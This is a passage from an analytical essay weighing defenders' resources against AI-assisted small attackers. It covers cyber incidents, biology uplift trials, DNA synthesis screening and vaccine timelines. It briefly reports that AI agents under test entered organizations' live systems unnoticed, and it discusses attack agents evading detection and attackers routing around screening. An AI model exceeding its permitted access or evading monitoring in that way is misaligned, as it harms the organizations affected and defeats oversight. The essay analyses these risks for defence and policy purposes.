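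The defenders lost most of their time after they had noticed the attack. According to Symantec's analysis of the institute's own report, which O'Brien presented, detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containing the intruder took another nine hours. Detection was about 1% of the 28-hour total, so a perfect detector would have saved only 19 minutes. If software had cut off the help desk server one minute after the alert, the intruder would have had 20 minutes instead of more than a day.

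Twenty minutes may still be too long for the most sensitive data. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a case reported by Microsoft in which an AI agent went from searching public code for exposed passwords to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. At that speed, the system holding the data must itself block the request.

The institute had already divided its network into sections, which kept the intruder from going deeper. DIVD CSIRT, its incident response team, opened a case on the break-in on September 22 and a second one on the Zammad flaws two days later. As a result of the investigation, the team told Zammad's developers about the flaws and warned other users to upgrade or take the program offline.

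### Whether AI helps detection more than deception

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI helps detection more than deception. An intruder has to deceive a computer or an employee into accepting hostile commands as legitimate, and keep the owner from noticing until the damage is done. Detection mostly means picking unusual events out of huge records. Machine learning is good at that, and defenders have far more records of their own networks than a small actor does.

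Several attacks in 2026 fit this argument. The Dutch agent made no serious attempt to hide. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also describe attacks by AI agents that can leave telltale bursts of activity. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which one operator's agent attacked about 460 targets by itself and mostly failed. It took data from three network devices and ran commands on 11 other machines.

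However, attackers could make their agents harder to notice by telling them to work slowly and copy the habits of ordinary staff, though this would slow them down somewhat. Human intruders already do this. Mandiant's median time before an intruder is noticed rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days in spying cases. Organizations were the first to notice in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and learned of the intrusion from somebody else in the rest. In India, AI agents that their developers were testing got into several organizations' live systems. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* quotes a security consultant who interprets the official advisory to mean that none of these organizations had noticed.

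Delays and frictions, which Lohn lists among the factors that shape the balance, can also help the defender, who can raise an alert at each barrier. But some barriers work mainly by using up the intruder's time, and these are less effective when AI does the work. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware attacker whose AI agents got through one layer of a company's defenses after another, doing work that would normally take people about two weeks. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and some of the details come from what the attacker said during ransom negotiations.

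A barrier holds up better if attackers can't get past it just by trying more times. An agent can search a thousand folders for a stored password in minutes, but it can't press the button on a security key in an employee's pocket, though it may persuade the employee to press it. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks someone into giving access, was the second most common way attackers got in among Mandiant's cases, so defenders have to protect the help desk as carefully as the server.

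*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is less optimistic about what it calls "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. It argues that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough, because AI will let attackers strike sooner. Maschmeyer's argument is of little help to such an organization if it keeps no records of its network or has nobody to read an alert at night.

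The evidence so far supports both sides, for different organizations. Clumsy agents are easy to spot where somebody watches the network and can act quickly. But according to Eurasia Review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, mostly on familiar weaknesses. Neglected systems have the most of these weaknesses. Verizon found that among outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took nearly eight months to fix.

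### Services that update themselves

When one company runs a program for all its customers, as with web-based email, it can repair every copy without waiting for anyone. Browsers and phones come close to this because they download updates automatically. A rich defender can then protect people who know nothing about security. During PHP2Shell, Cloudflare's filter similarly protected customers who had not yet repaired PHP on their websites, though the filter couldn't make the repair itself.

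Defenders' resources are probably enough to keep ordinary losses tolerable for these services. The worst case is harder to judge, because an attacker who takes over a provider may reach all its customers at once. The FBI says attackers used ARTEX in an October 2026 break-in at ConnectWise, whose software many IT firms use to manage other companies' computers. The Blaze reports that the attackers then tried to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A provider that can update all its customers within an hour needs much stricter protection for its update system than a single company does.

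### Hospitals and small firms

Shutting down a website for an afternoon is a defense that causes little disruption, but a hospital can't as easily switch off the system that shows doctors which medicines a patient takes. It may have to keep an unpatched machine running while staff test the update, and until then it can only limit what else that machine can reach. A small firm could often accept a short interruption but may have nobody available to order one. If an alert arrives on Friday night and the firm's outside technician reads it on Monday, the intruder has had more than twice as long as in the Dutch case.

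Most small firms survive a typical attack. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, was involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied. But 69% of ransomware victims said they did not pay, and the median payment was just under $140,000. Most of these losses seem recoverable in the sense used earlier, though a payment of that size could close a small company.

Recovery depends on backups, and attackers now target them. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that delete stored copies and lock up the systems that run many virtual machines. He recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter, under accounts separate from those of the main network. Neither measure requires advanced AI. A small firm that already has such backups can restore its files after an attack, but it can't take back stolen data.

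Defensive resources are enough to protect hospitals and small firms only where another organization applies them. A large cloud company could patch and monitor a clinic's systems at little extra cost, while the clinic would struggle to hire even one specialist for nights and weekends. Without that help, it's hard to argue that these organizations meet a reasonable threshold for protection, especially where an interruption can kill patients.

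### Industrial equipment

Operators of power and water systems can rarely shut them down to install a patch. Repairs to energy equipment can be slow, judging by DIVD CSIRT's case list. Its case on six flaws in Enphase gateways, which connect home solar panels to the internet, lasted 841 days, and one on Mennekes charging stations for electric cars lasted 673. A case on React2shell, an earlier flaw in web software, lasted three days.

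The lengths of these cases don't show how long any particular device was exposed, because the institute may close a case early or late and a manufacturer may release a patch well before it closes. The difference between three days and more than two years is still too large to ignore. Cases on several other makers of solar and charging equipment were still open in December 2026.

Detection is also weaker on routers and other network devices, because many of them can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher describes malicious software that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Companies often keep their records for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is gone by the time someone notices. The groups behind these intrusions are mostly state-backed spies, but the same gaps in detection would help a small actor with a good enough tool.

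Money can help operators if it pays for isolating equipment from outside networks. A pump controller that no outside network can reach is safe from most remote attackers, even if it is twenty years old. For equipment that has to be online, such as most home solar panels, more AI for finding flaws adds little until manufacturers can install the repairs themselves. Defenders' resources are therefore not yet enough to protect connected equipment that nobody maintains. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much damage an attacker could do with that equipment.

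### Mirai and the worst case

Small groups have caused wide disruption through neglected devices before. In 2016 three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that broke into cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices, enough to flood a target with more traffic than it could handle. After its creators published the code, other people used a version of it on October 21, 2016, against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for much of the day.

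Mirai needed no AI and no unknown flaw. It worked because owners had little reason to secure their devices. A camera that took part in the attack still worked as a camera, and the damage fell on Dyn. Once the code was published, anyone could build on it, much as anyone can alter an open-weight model. The police caught Mirai's three creators, but its descendants are still in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports a sharp rise in their attacks on PHP servers in 2025, and the security company Sophos blocked an attempt to install one through PHP2Shell.

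If an attack through PHP2Shell had worked on just 1% of the 34.4 million installations that were still vulnerable on October 23, the attacker would have controlled about 344,000 servers. That is more than half as many machines as Mirai had at its peak, and servers usually have much faster connections than cameras, so the attack could have caused an outage at least as large as the one in 2016. The outage would still have been recoverable, because network companies can filter the traffic and owners can rebuild the servers.

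To become a catastrophe, a single cyberattack would have to work on many different systems, spread faster than people could disconnect them, destroy something that matters to survival and prevent recovery. NotPetya probably came closest. In 2017, Russian military hackers used a Ukrainian accounting program to spread software that destroyed data around the world. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion, but the affected companies rebuilt their networks within weeks or months.

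A small actor with unrestricted AI might one day cause as much damage as NotPetya, since AI can supply much of the skilled labor that only states used to have. Deaths on the scale of a pandemic seem much less likely, because a cyberattack doesn't spread from person to person and hospitals can use paper records for a while. The more realistic worst case is a regional failure of power or hospital systems that lasts for days, long enough for some patients to die.

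## Biological defense: stopping an attack before release

Losses from an epidemic can't be recovered, so biological defenders gain more than software owners do from stopping an attack early. To start an epidemic deliberately, a small actor needs intent, enough knowledge, the right materials, practical laboratory skill and a way to release the pathogen.

Spending strengthens some of these barriers more than others. Police can watch known extremist groups, but a person who plans alone and tells nobody is hard to find. Open-weight models have made knowledge difficult to control. Materials are easier to control because an attacker, however good their AI is, still needs physical goods from a supplier, who can refuse to provide them.

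### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, its own laboratories and far more money than the small actors considered here. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, so nobody is known to have fallen ill. Investigators recognized the release as an attack only years later. The cult's attempts with botulinum toxin also failed. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people.

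Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and money for a biological attack and carried out a release, but it failed because its materials and skills were inadequate. The authorities did little to cause that failure, since Japanese police were slow to investigate a religious organization. The difficulty of the biology protected people, and AI help could weaken that protection.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the knowledge, skill and legitimate access to the material, so only his intent could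 have revealed the threat, and nobody acted on it in time.

Neither case fits the definition of a small actor well, because Aum was too large and Ivins worked in a state laboratory. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so neither attacker could have started an epidemic with it. Still, the comparison suggests that one trained insider can be more dangerous than a rich group of amateurs. The main question about AI is whether it can give amateurs the insider's advantages.

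### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public test so far took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory on five harmless tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

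The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to testing unrestricted AI than a trial of the public versions would have.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, but a large effect in either direction is also possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

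The participants with AI did make more progress along the way. The researchers split the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. On the task with the most successes, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group passed, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

After the trial, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The model suggests that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Small gains at each step can compound, but the estimated multiplier for completing all three core tasks is only 1.3, with a similarly wide interval.

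The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The forecasters' error is relevant to Righetti's estimates, which also rely on expert judgment. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, assumed that AI coaching could multiply the number of people able to engineer a virus by eleven. The trial shows no sign of a change that large from mid-2025 models. But it measured novices' success rate over eight weeks, not the number of capable people, so it can't refute his assumption about better models.

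### Why the models helped so little

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle equipment may teach more than reading instructions. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Missing hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, an American research institute, analyzed the participants' chat records and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Novices have trouble noticing these errors because they don't know what a correct answer looks like.

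The trial is less reassuring about newer models because wrong advice was one of the obstacles. If participants had lacked only manual skill, more accurate answers would have changed little. But developers are steadily reducing wrong advice, so a 2026 model might do better with the same participants.

Trials of work on paper or on a computer have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

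Results have also changed as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. In a later Anthropic trial, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without AI, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. That trial tested planning, however, and Anthropic's eight-person laboratory study found no evidence of uplift.

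Participants in the laboratory trial probably succeeded more often than a novice starting from nothing would, because they had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and practice using AI outside set hours. The trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The companies would benefit from a finding that AI helped only a little, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and the researchers registered their main analysis before they knew who had used AI.

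### Developers' judgments about their own models

AI developers have acted as if the danger could be greater than the trial suggests. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI continued this approach in February 2026 by treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework.

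These decisions don't contradict the trial, because they were based on a different question. Hong and colleagues asked how much AI adds to what a novice can do with today's internet. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A company that adds safeguards as a precaution also needs less evidence than a scientist who claims to have found an effect. If a false alarm would annoy some customers but a missed danger could kill a million people, a company can reasonably add safeguards even if it thinks the danger is unlikely.

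Outsiders have had little chance to check such judgments. Homeland Security Newswire notes that SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and SecureBio calls its review the first of its kind. The secrecy is partly justified, since a full account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But it means the public mostly has to trust companies that both sell the models and judge how dangerous they are.

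The trial and the developers' decisions don't show how likely a real attacker would be to succeed with a 2026 model. The trial's models are more than a year old, and "we could not rule it out" is not an estimate of the risk. The developers' safeguards don't apply to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Defenders who can't rely on keeping knowledge from attackers have to put more effort into controlling materials.

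### How synthesis screening works

Biologists routinely order custom DNA and RNA from companies that make it to a written sequence. Synthesis screening is a check on what a customer orders and who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowing about a pathogen and having one. A typical order goes through five steps:

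1. The customer sends the company a sequence and identifying details.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", the software flags the order, as *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains.
3. Staff decide whether the match matters. Many flagged sequences are harmless, because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with ordinary ones.
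4. For a match that does matter, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. A virologist at a university may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.
5. The company fills, delays or refuses the order, keeps a record and may report it to the authorities. US government guidance in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* also recommends checking anyone who later receives a sequence of concern from the original customer.

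Checking the customer matters as much as the software, because even a perfect sequence match can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Neither check can catch an insider of the kind Ivins was alleged to be, who would pass the customer check and may not need to order anything.

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, which complicates screening because no company sees each order unless the machine itself requires a check.

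### Testing the software against AI-designed proteins

Database matching works best when a threat resembles something already in the database. AI protein design tools can produce sequences that differ quite a bit from natural ones but may still have the same function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested whether screening software would recognize AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. They worked entirely on computers and made no proteins.

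At first, the screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers reported this privately to the toolmakers, as security researchers do with software flaws, and worked with them on a fix. The updated tools detected on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

The 97% figure is an average over one collection of computer-generated designs, and it applies only to companies that installed the update. The detection rate for real attackers could be higher or lower, because their orders might be easier or harder to recognize. But the episode is a good example of the resource gap helping defenders, as intended, because they found the weakness first and a small number of toolmakers could fix it for many companies at once.

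The same approach may not work indefinitely. Several of the same researchers, with staff of DNA companies and screening firms, returned to the problem in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may prevent wide access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

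One response is to predict what a sequence would do, regardless of which known sequences it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because a protein must obey physical and chemical constraints to work, and a model can learn those constraints. It proposes starting with toxins, which are simpler than the traits that let a pathogen infect people. Defensive AI could help a great deal here, and defenders have the laboratories and data to develop it. But even a perfect detector would protect only the companies that use it.

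### Attackers can choose where to order

Suppose companies screen 80% of all orders and detect 97% of the dangerous ones they screen. If attackers placed their orders at random, screening would catch

0.80 × 0.97 = 77.6%

of them. But attackers don't have to order at random. One who knows of a company that doesn't screen can order there, and the chance of being caught by screening falls to zero.

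| Orders that companies screen | Detection rate | Caught if attackers order at random | Caught if attackers know who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | 0% |
| 100% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Better software at the companies that already screen can raise the chance of catching a dangerous order placed at random from 77.6% to at most 80%. It doesn't help against an informed attacker, however much the companies spend. Extending screening from 80% to 95% of orders doesn't help either, because that attacker can still use a company that doesn't screen. The benefit against an informed attacker comes only when the last company starts to screen. This is the weakest-link protection described earlier, and the company that matters most may be the one least interested in improving.

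Real attackers fall somewhere between the two columns, because they may not know which companies are lax. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes this uncertainty among Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants policies and public statements to avoid revealing which companies might let a dangerous order through. It also wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests.

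If half of attackers know which suppliers don't screen and the rest order at random, the scheme with 80% coverage catches 39% of them. If only a tenth know, it catches 70%. Secrecy therefore helps a lot, but one leak could undo it for everybody. It may also conflict with certification, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. Anyone with that information can work out which ones aren't, though some of those may still screen.

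Reporting matters for a similar reason. If a refusal has no further consequences, an attacker who orders at random can try again, and three independent tries would give a 53% chance that at least one gets through. If the first flagged order leads to a police visit, the attacker's chance stays close to the 22% of a single try.

### Why some companies don't screen

Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a competitor that screens less. Many responsible companies follow a common protocol, but nothing forces the others to join. Gammack wants the government to regulate the industry, which would benefit his company because less careful competitors would have to bear the same costs.

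Screening doesn't seem to cost much compared with its benefits. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and notes that free screening software is now available. The ratio depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well. But even if the ratio is very good, a company has little reason to screen if it pays the cost and the rest of society gets the benefit.

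Richer defenders could pay for screening at companies that can't afford it, which would be a better use of money than more software at companies that already screen. But some companies would still refuse to screen because they see the lack of checks as a selling point. A rule requiring every company to screen would cover them too, and companies that screen would no longer be at a cost disadvantage.

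The rule would also have to reach other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so an American law would not cover many companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could use its market to spread screening abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American requirements. This would give little incentive to screen to companies that sell only in their own countries.

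### Screening law in late 2026

The United States tightened its rules on November 5, 2026, with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American organization that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

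To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening tools. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

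The policy improves on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. New benchtop machines will also have to refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorized. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, the buyers a small actor would most resemble. A supplier that serves only these buyers has no new duty to screen.

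Biologists who welcomed the policy also saw gaps in it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some of the wording too vague, though he hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work.

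Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules. The House has its own bill, and in mid-November NTI was urging Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term. The heads of several leading AI companies also support mandatory screening, though DNA companies would bear most of the cost.

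The European Union may go further than the American policy, but more slowly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create common duties to screen and report orders for certain high-risk products, as well as rules for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Act would bind suppliers throughout the EU, whoever pays for the research. But Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on the proposal in June 2026. Until the Act becomes law, buyers may face different checks, or none, depending on the member state.

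Britain's guidance for suppliers and users is voluntary, as the UK government has confirmed. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering a law that would make companies check their customers and report suspicious orders. So none of the three yet requires every supplier to screen every customer.

### How far universal screening could reduce the risk

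Righetti's central estimate of the risk from lone attackers with AI coaching is 1.0% a year. As a rough illustration, suppose every such attack needed synthetic DNA from a company and no company yet screened orders. Screening 80% of orders would reduce the risk to about 0.22% a year if attackers chose companies at random, but would leave it at 1.0% if they all knew which companies didn't screen. Universal screening would reduce it to 0.03%, well below the illustrative limit of 0.1% suggested earlier.

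This calculation is too favorable to screening. Many companies already screen, so Righetti's estimate presumably includes some of the benefit of screening. His 90% range also extends to 13% a year, and at that level universal screening would leave a risk of 0.39%, about four times the limit.

The assumption that every attacker needs synthetic DNA matters even more. Gronvall warns that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. If half of the risk came from attackers who didn't need to order synthetic DNA, universal screening would reduce the 1.0% only to about 0.5%. Separate controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens would have to cover part of the remaining risk.

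Defenders' greater resources are therefore not yet enough to stop small actors reliably before release. Stronger screening models would help little while attackers can order from companies that don't use them. Binding rules could make defenders' existing tools much more effective, but attackers would still have some other routes. Gronvall supports screening and also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would be needed whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

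## Biological defense: detecting and containing an outbreak

If an attacker releases a pathogen, the possible harm depends above all on whether the disease spreads between people. Anthrax doesn't, so a release can harm only people exposed to the spores. In a crowded city that could mean thousands of people, but the number exposed doesn't double every few days while officials work out what happened. Antibiotics usually prevent the illness if people take them early enough, and American cities plan to get them to everyone at risk within 48 hours of deciding to do so. Health agencies can buy the drugs years ahead, so a rich defender can limit the damage.

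A contagious pathogen has no such limit. The attacker has to infect only a few people, who then infect others. Since no small actor is known to have done this, the best evidence about responding to such an attack comes from natural outbreaks.

### How delay multiplies infections

Suppose an outbreak has infected N people when officials detect it, and the total doubles every d days. After t more days the total is

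N × 2^(t/d).

The table starts from 100 infections at detection. In the last column, officials detect the same outbreak 20 days sooner and finish a 100-day response 20 days sooner.

| Doubling time | Total after 50 days | Total after 100 days | Total if the 100-day response starts 20 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 102,000 | 105 million | 6.6 million |
| 10 days | 3,200 | 102,000 | 26,000 |

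Detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier cuts the total sixteenfold at the faster rate, where 20 days is four doublings, but only fourfold at the slower rate, where it is two.

Slowing the spread can help as much as speeding up the response, because the total number of cases depends only on the response time divided by the doubling time (t/d). If the response takes 100 days, lengthening the doubling time from five days to ten reduces the total about a thousandfold. Keeping the five-day doubling time but finishing the response in 50 days has the same effect.

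Slowing an outbreak doesn't require a large change in transmission. Suppose each infected person infects two others, five days later on average. If precautions prevent 29% of those infections, each person infects about 1.4 others, and new infections double every ten days instead of every five. If precautions prevent half, each person infects only one other and the outbreak stops growing.

The formula is a guide only to the early weeks. With a five-day doubling time, it gives more infections than there are people on Earth after about 131 days. It ignores immunity among people who have recovered and the fear that keeps many people at home before any government tells them to stay. Small outbreaks also sometimes die out by chance.

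Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. The starting figure of 100 may be far too low, since doctors could easily miss 100 people with what looks like flu, and a deliberate release might infect many people at once. An outbreak also keeps growing after a vaccine is ready, because health workers still have to give it to people and immunity takes a week or more to develop. If that adds 20 days at the faster rate, the total grows another sixteenfold.

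### From the first infections to a delivered vaccine

The first delay, before anyone notices the outbreak, is the hardest to measure. The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and China reported a cluster of cases on the last day of that month. A newer strain of mpox, clade Ib, went unrecognized for longer. According to *Metagenomics*, by SecureBio Detection (the part of SecureBio that looks for new outbreaks), the outbreak began in September 2023 and scientists identified the strain four months later. The first validated PCR test, which looks for a known genetic sequence, took another seven months.

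For the later steps, the COVID-19 vaccine made by the American company Moderna gives a good timeline. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Step | Dates | Days | Likely saving from better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, from the reported cluster to a public genome | December 31, 2019 to January 11, 2020 | 11 | A few days at most |
| Vaccine design | January 11 to 13 | 2 | Little here, more for an unfamiliar virus |
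| First batch and checks before the first injection | January 13 to March 16 | 63 | Some |
| Trials and American authorization | March 16 to December 18 | 277 | Some analysis and paperwork |
| Delivery to 40% of people in every country | From December 18, 2020 | Over 378 | Very little |

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days, less than 1% of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorization, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. Moderna could work that fast because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target. With an unfamiliar virus, finding the target might take months, and AI could save much of that time.

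Identification was slow partly for reasons unrelated to science. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before the genome became public.

Researchers running a trial have to wait a fixed time for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and then until enough people in the comparison group catch the disease. But defenders can start trials sooner by preparing for them. allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026) describes "warm" trial sites, which have staff and equipment in place before an outbreak. In October 2026 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, announced up to $8.2 million more to prepare such research in West Africa.

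Manufacturing doesn't have its own row because it overlapped with the trials. Governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This is one of the clearest cases of defenders using money to save time, since a poorer buyer would have had to wait for the trial results.

Delivery was the longest step. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90 countries missed the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of their people by the end of 2021, and that more than 40 did not reach even 20%. Even so, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year.

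Small delays in delivering vaccines lead to many deaths. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* models the campaign in Rio de Janeiro and estimates that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating people about 25% faster would have prevented about 15,000 deaths, roughly a fifth of those that occurred after vaccination began.

### The 100 Days Mission

The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on December 8, 2020, 332 days after the genome became public. In 2021 CEPI proposed cutting this to 100 days for the next pandemic, and the G7 and G20 governments backed the goal.

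Moderna took 65 days to design its vaccine, make a first batch and give the first injection. At that pace, a 100-day goal would leave only 35 days for trials and authorization, which took Moderna 277 days. The goal is therefore realistic only if researchers do most of the work before the outbreak, for example by testing vaccines against related viruses so that regulators already know the method is safe.

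Barnsley and colleagues used a model to estimate that starting COVID-19 vaccination on day 100, April 20, 2020, would have prevented 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021, mostly in lower-middle-income countries. Adding more factories and stronger health systems raises the estimate to 11.0 million, so about a quarter of the possible benefit depends on making and delivering doses rather than developing the vaccine faster.

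The estimate assumes that the earlier vaccines would have worked equally well and that each country would have kept its restrictions for just as long. If countries had used the vaccines to reopen sooner, the number of deaths prevented would have fallen to 5.8 million. CEPI helped fund the study but had no role in the analysis.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the 100-day goal is not yet achievable in many areas. Several large donors cut their funding in 2025, and the United States closed a program for new vaccines and a group of research centers for antiviral drugs. The systems for launching an emergency response have not been tested enough. The report expects AI to speed up vaccine design and the search for existing drugs that might work, but these gains help little if nobody pays for the later steps.

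In September 2026 Norway and Britain pledged a combined $240 million to CEPI's next five-year plan, and Ethiopia promised to continue its support (CEPI, 2026). A report announced in the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) looks at how defense and health agencies could work together on the mission. Defense agencies have much larger budgets than most health programs, so their help could matter a great deal.

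An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested these arrangements. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, and the licensed Ebola vaccines target a different species. According to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026), officials had confirmed more than 7,200 cases and 3,500 deaths by September 13, 2026, and there was still no licensed vaccine. That day's official report was the 122nd on the outbreak, so if officials issue one a day, the response had already passed 100 days.

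CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) announced funding in late August for a fifth vaccine candidate, which had not yet reached human trials. Defenders had money, modern vaccine methods and experience with a closely related virus, and nobody was trying to evade them. Their progress under these conditions makes it hard to assume that they could produce a vaccine within 100 days of a deliberate attack.

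### Looking for unknown pathogens in wastewater

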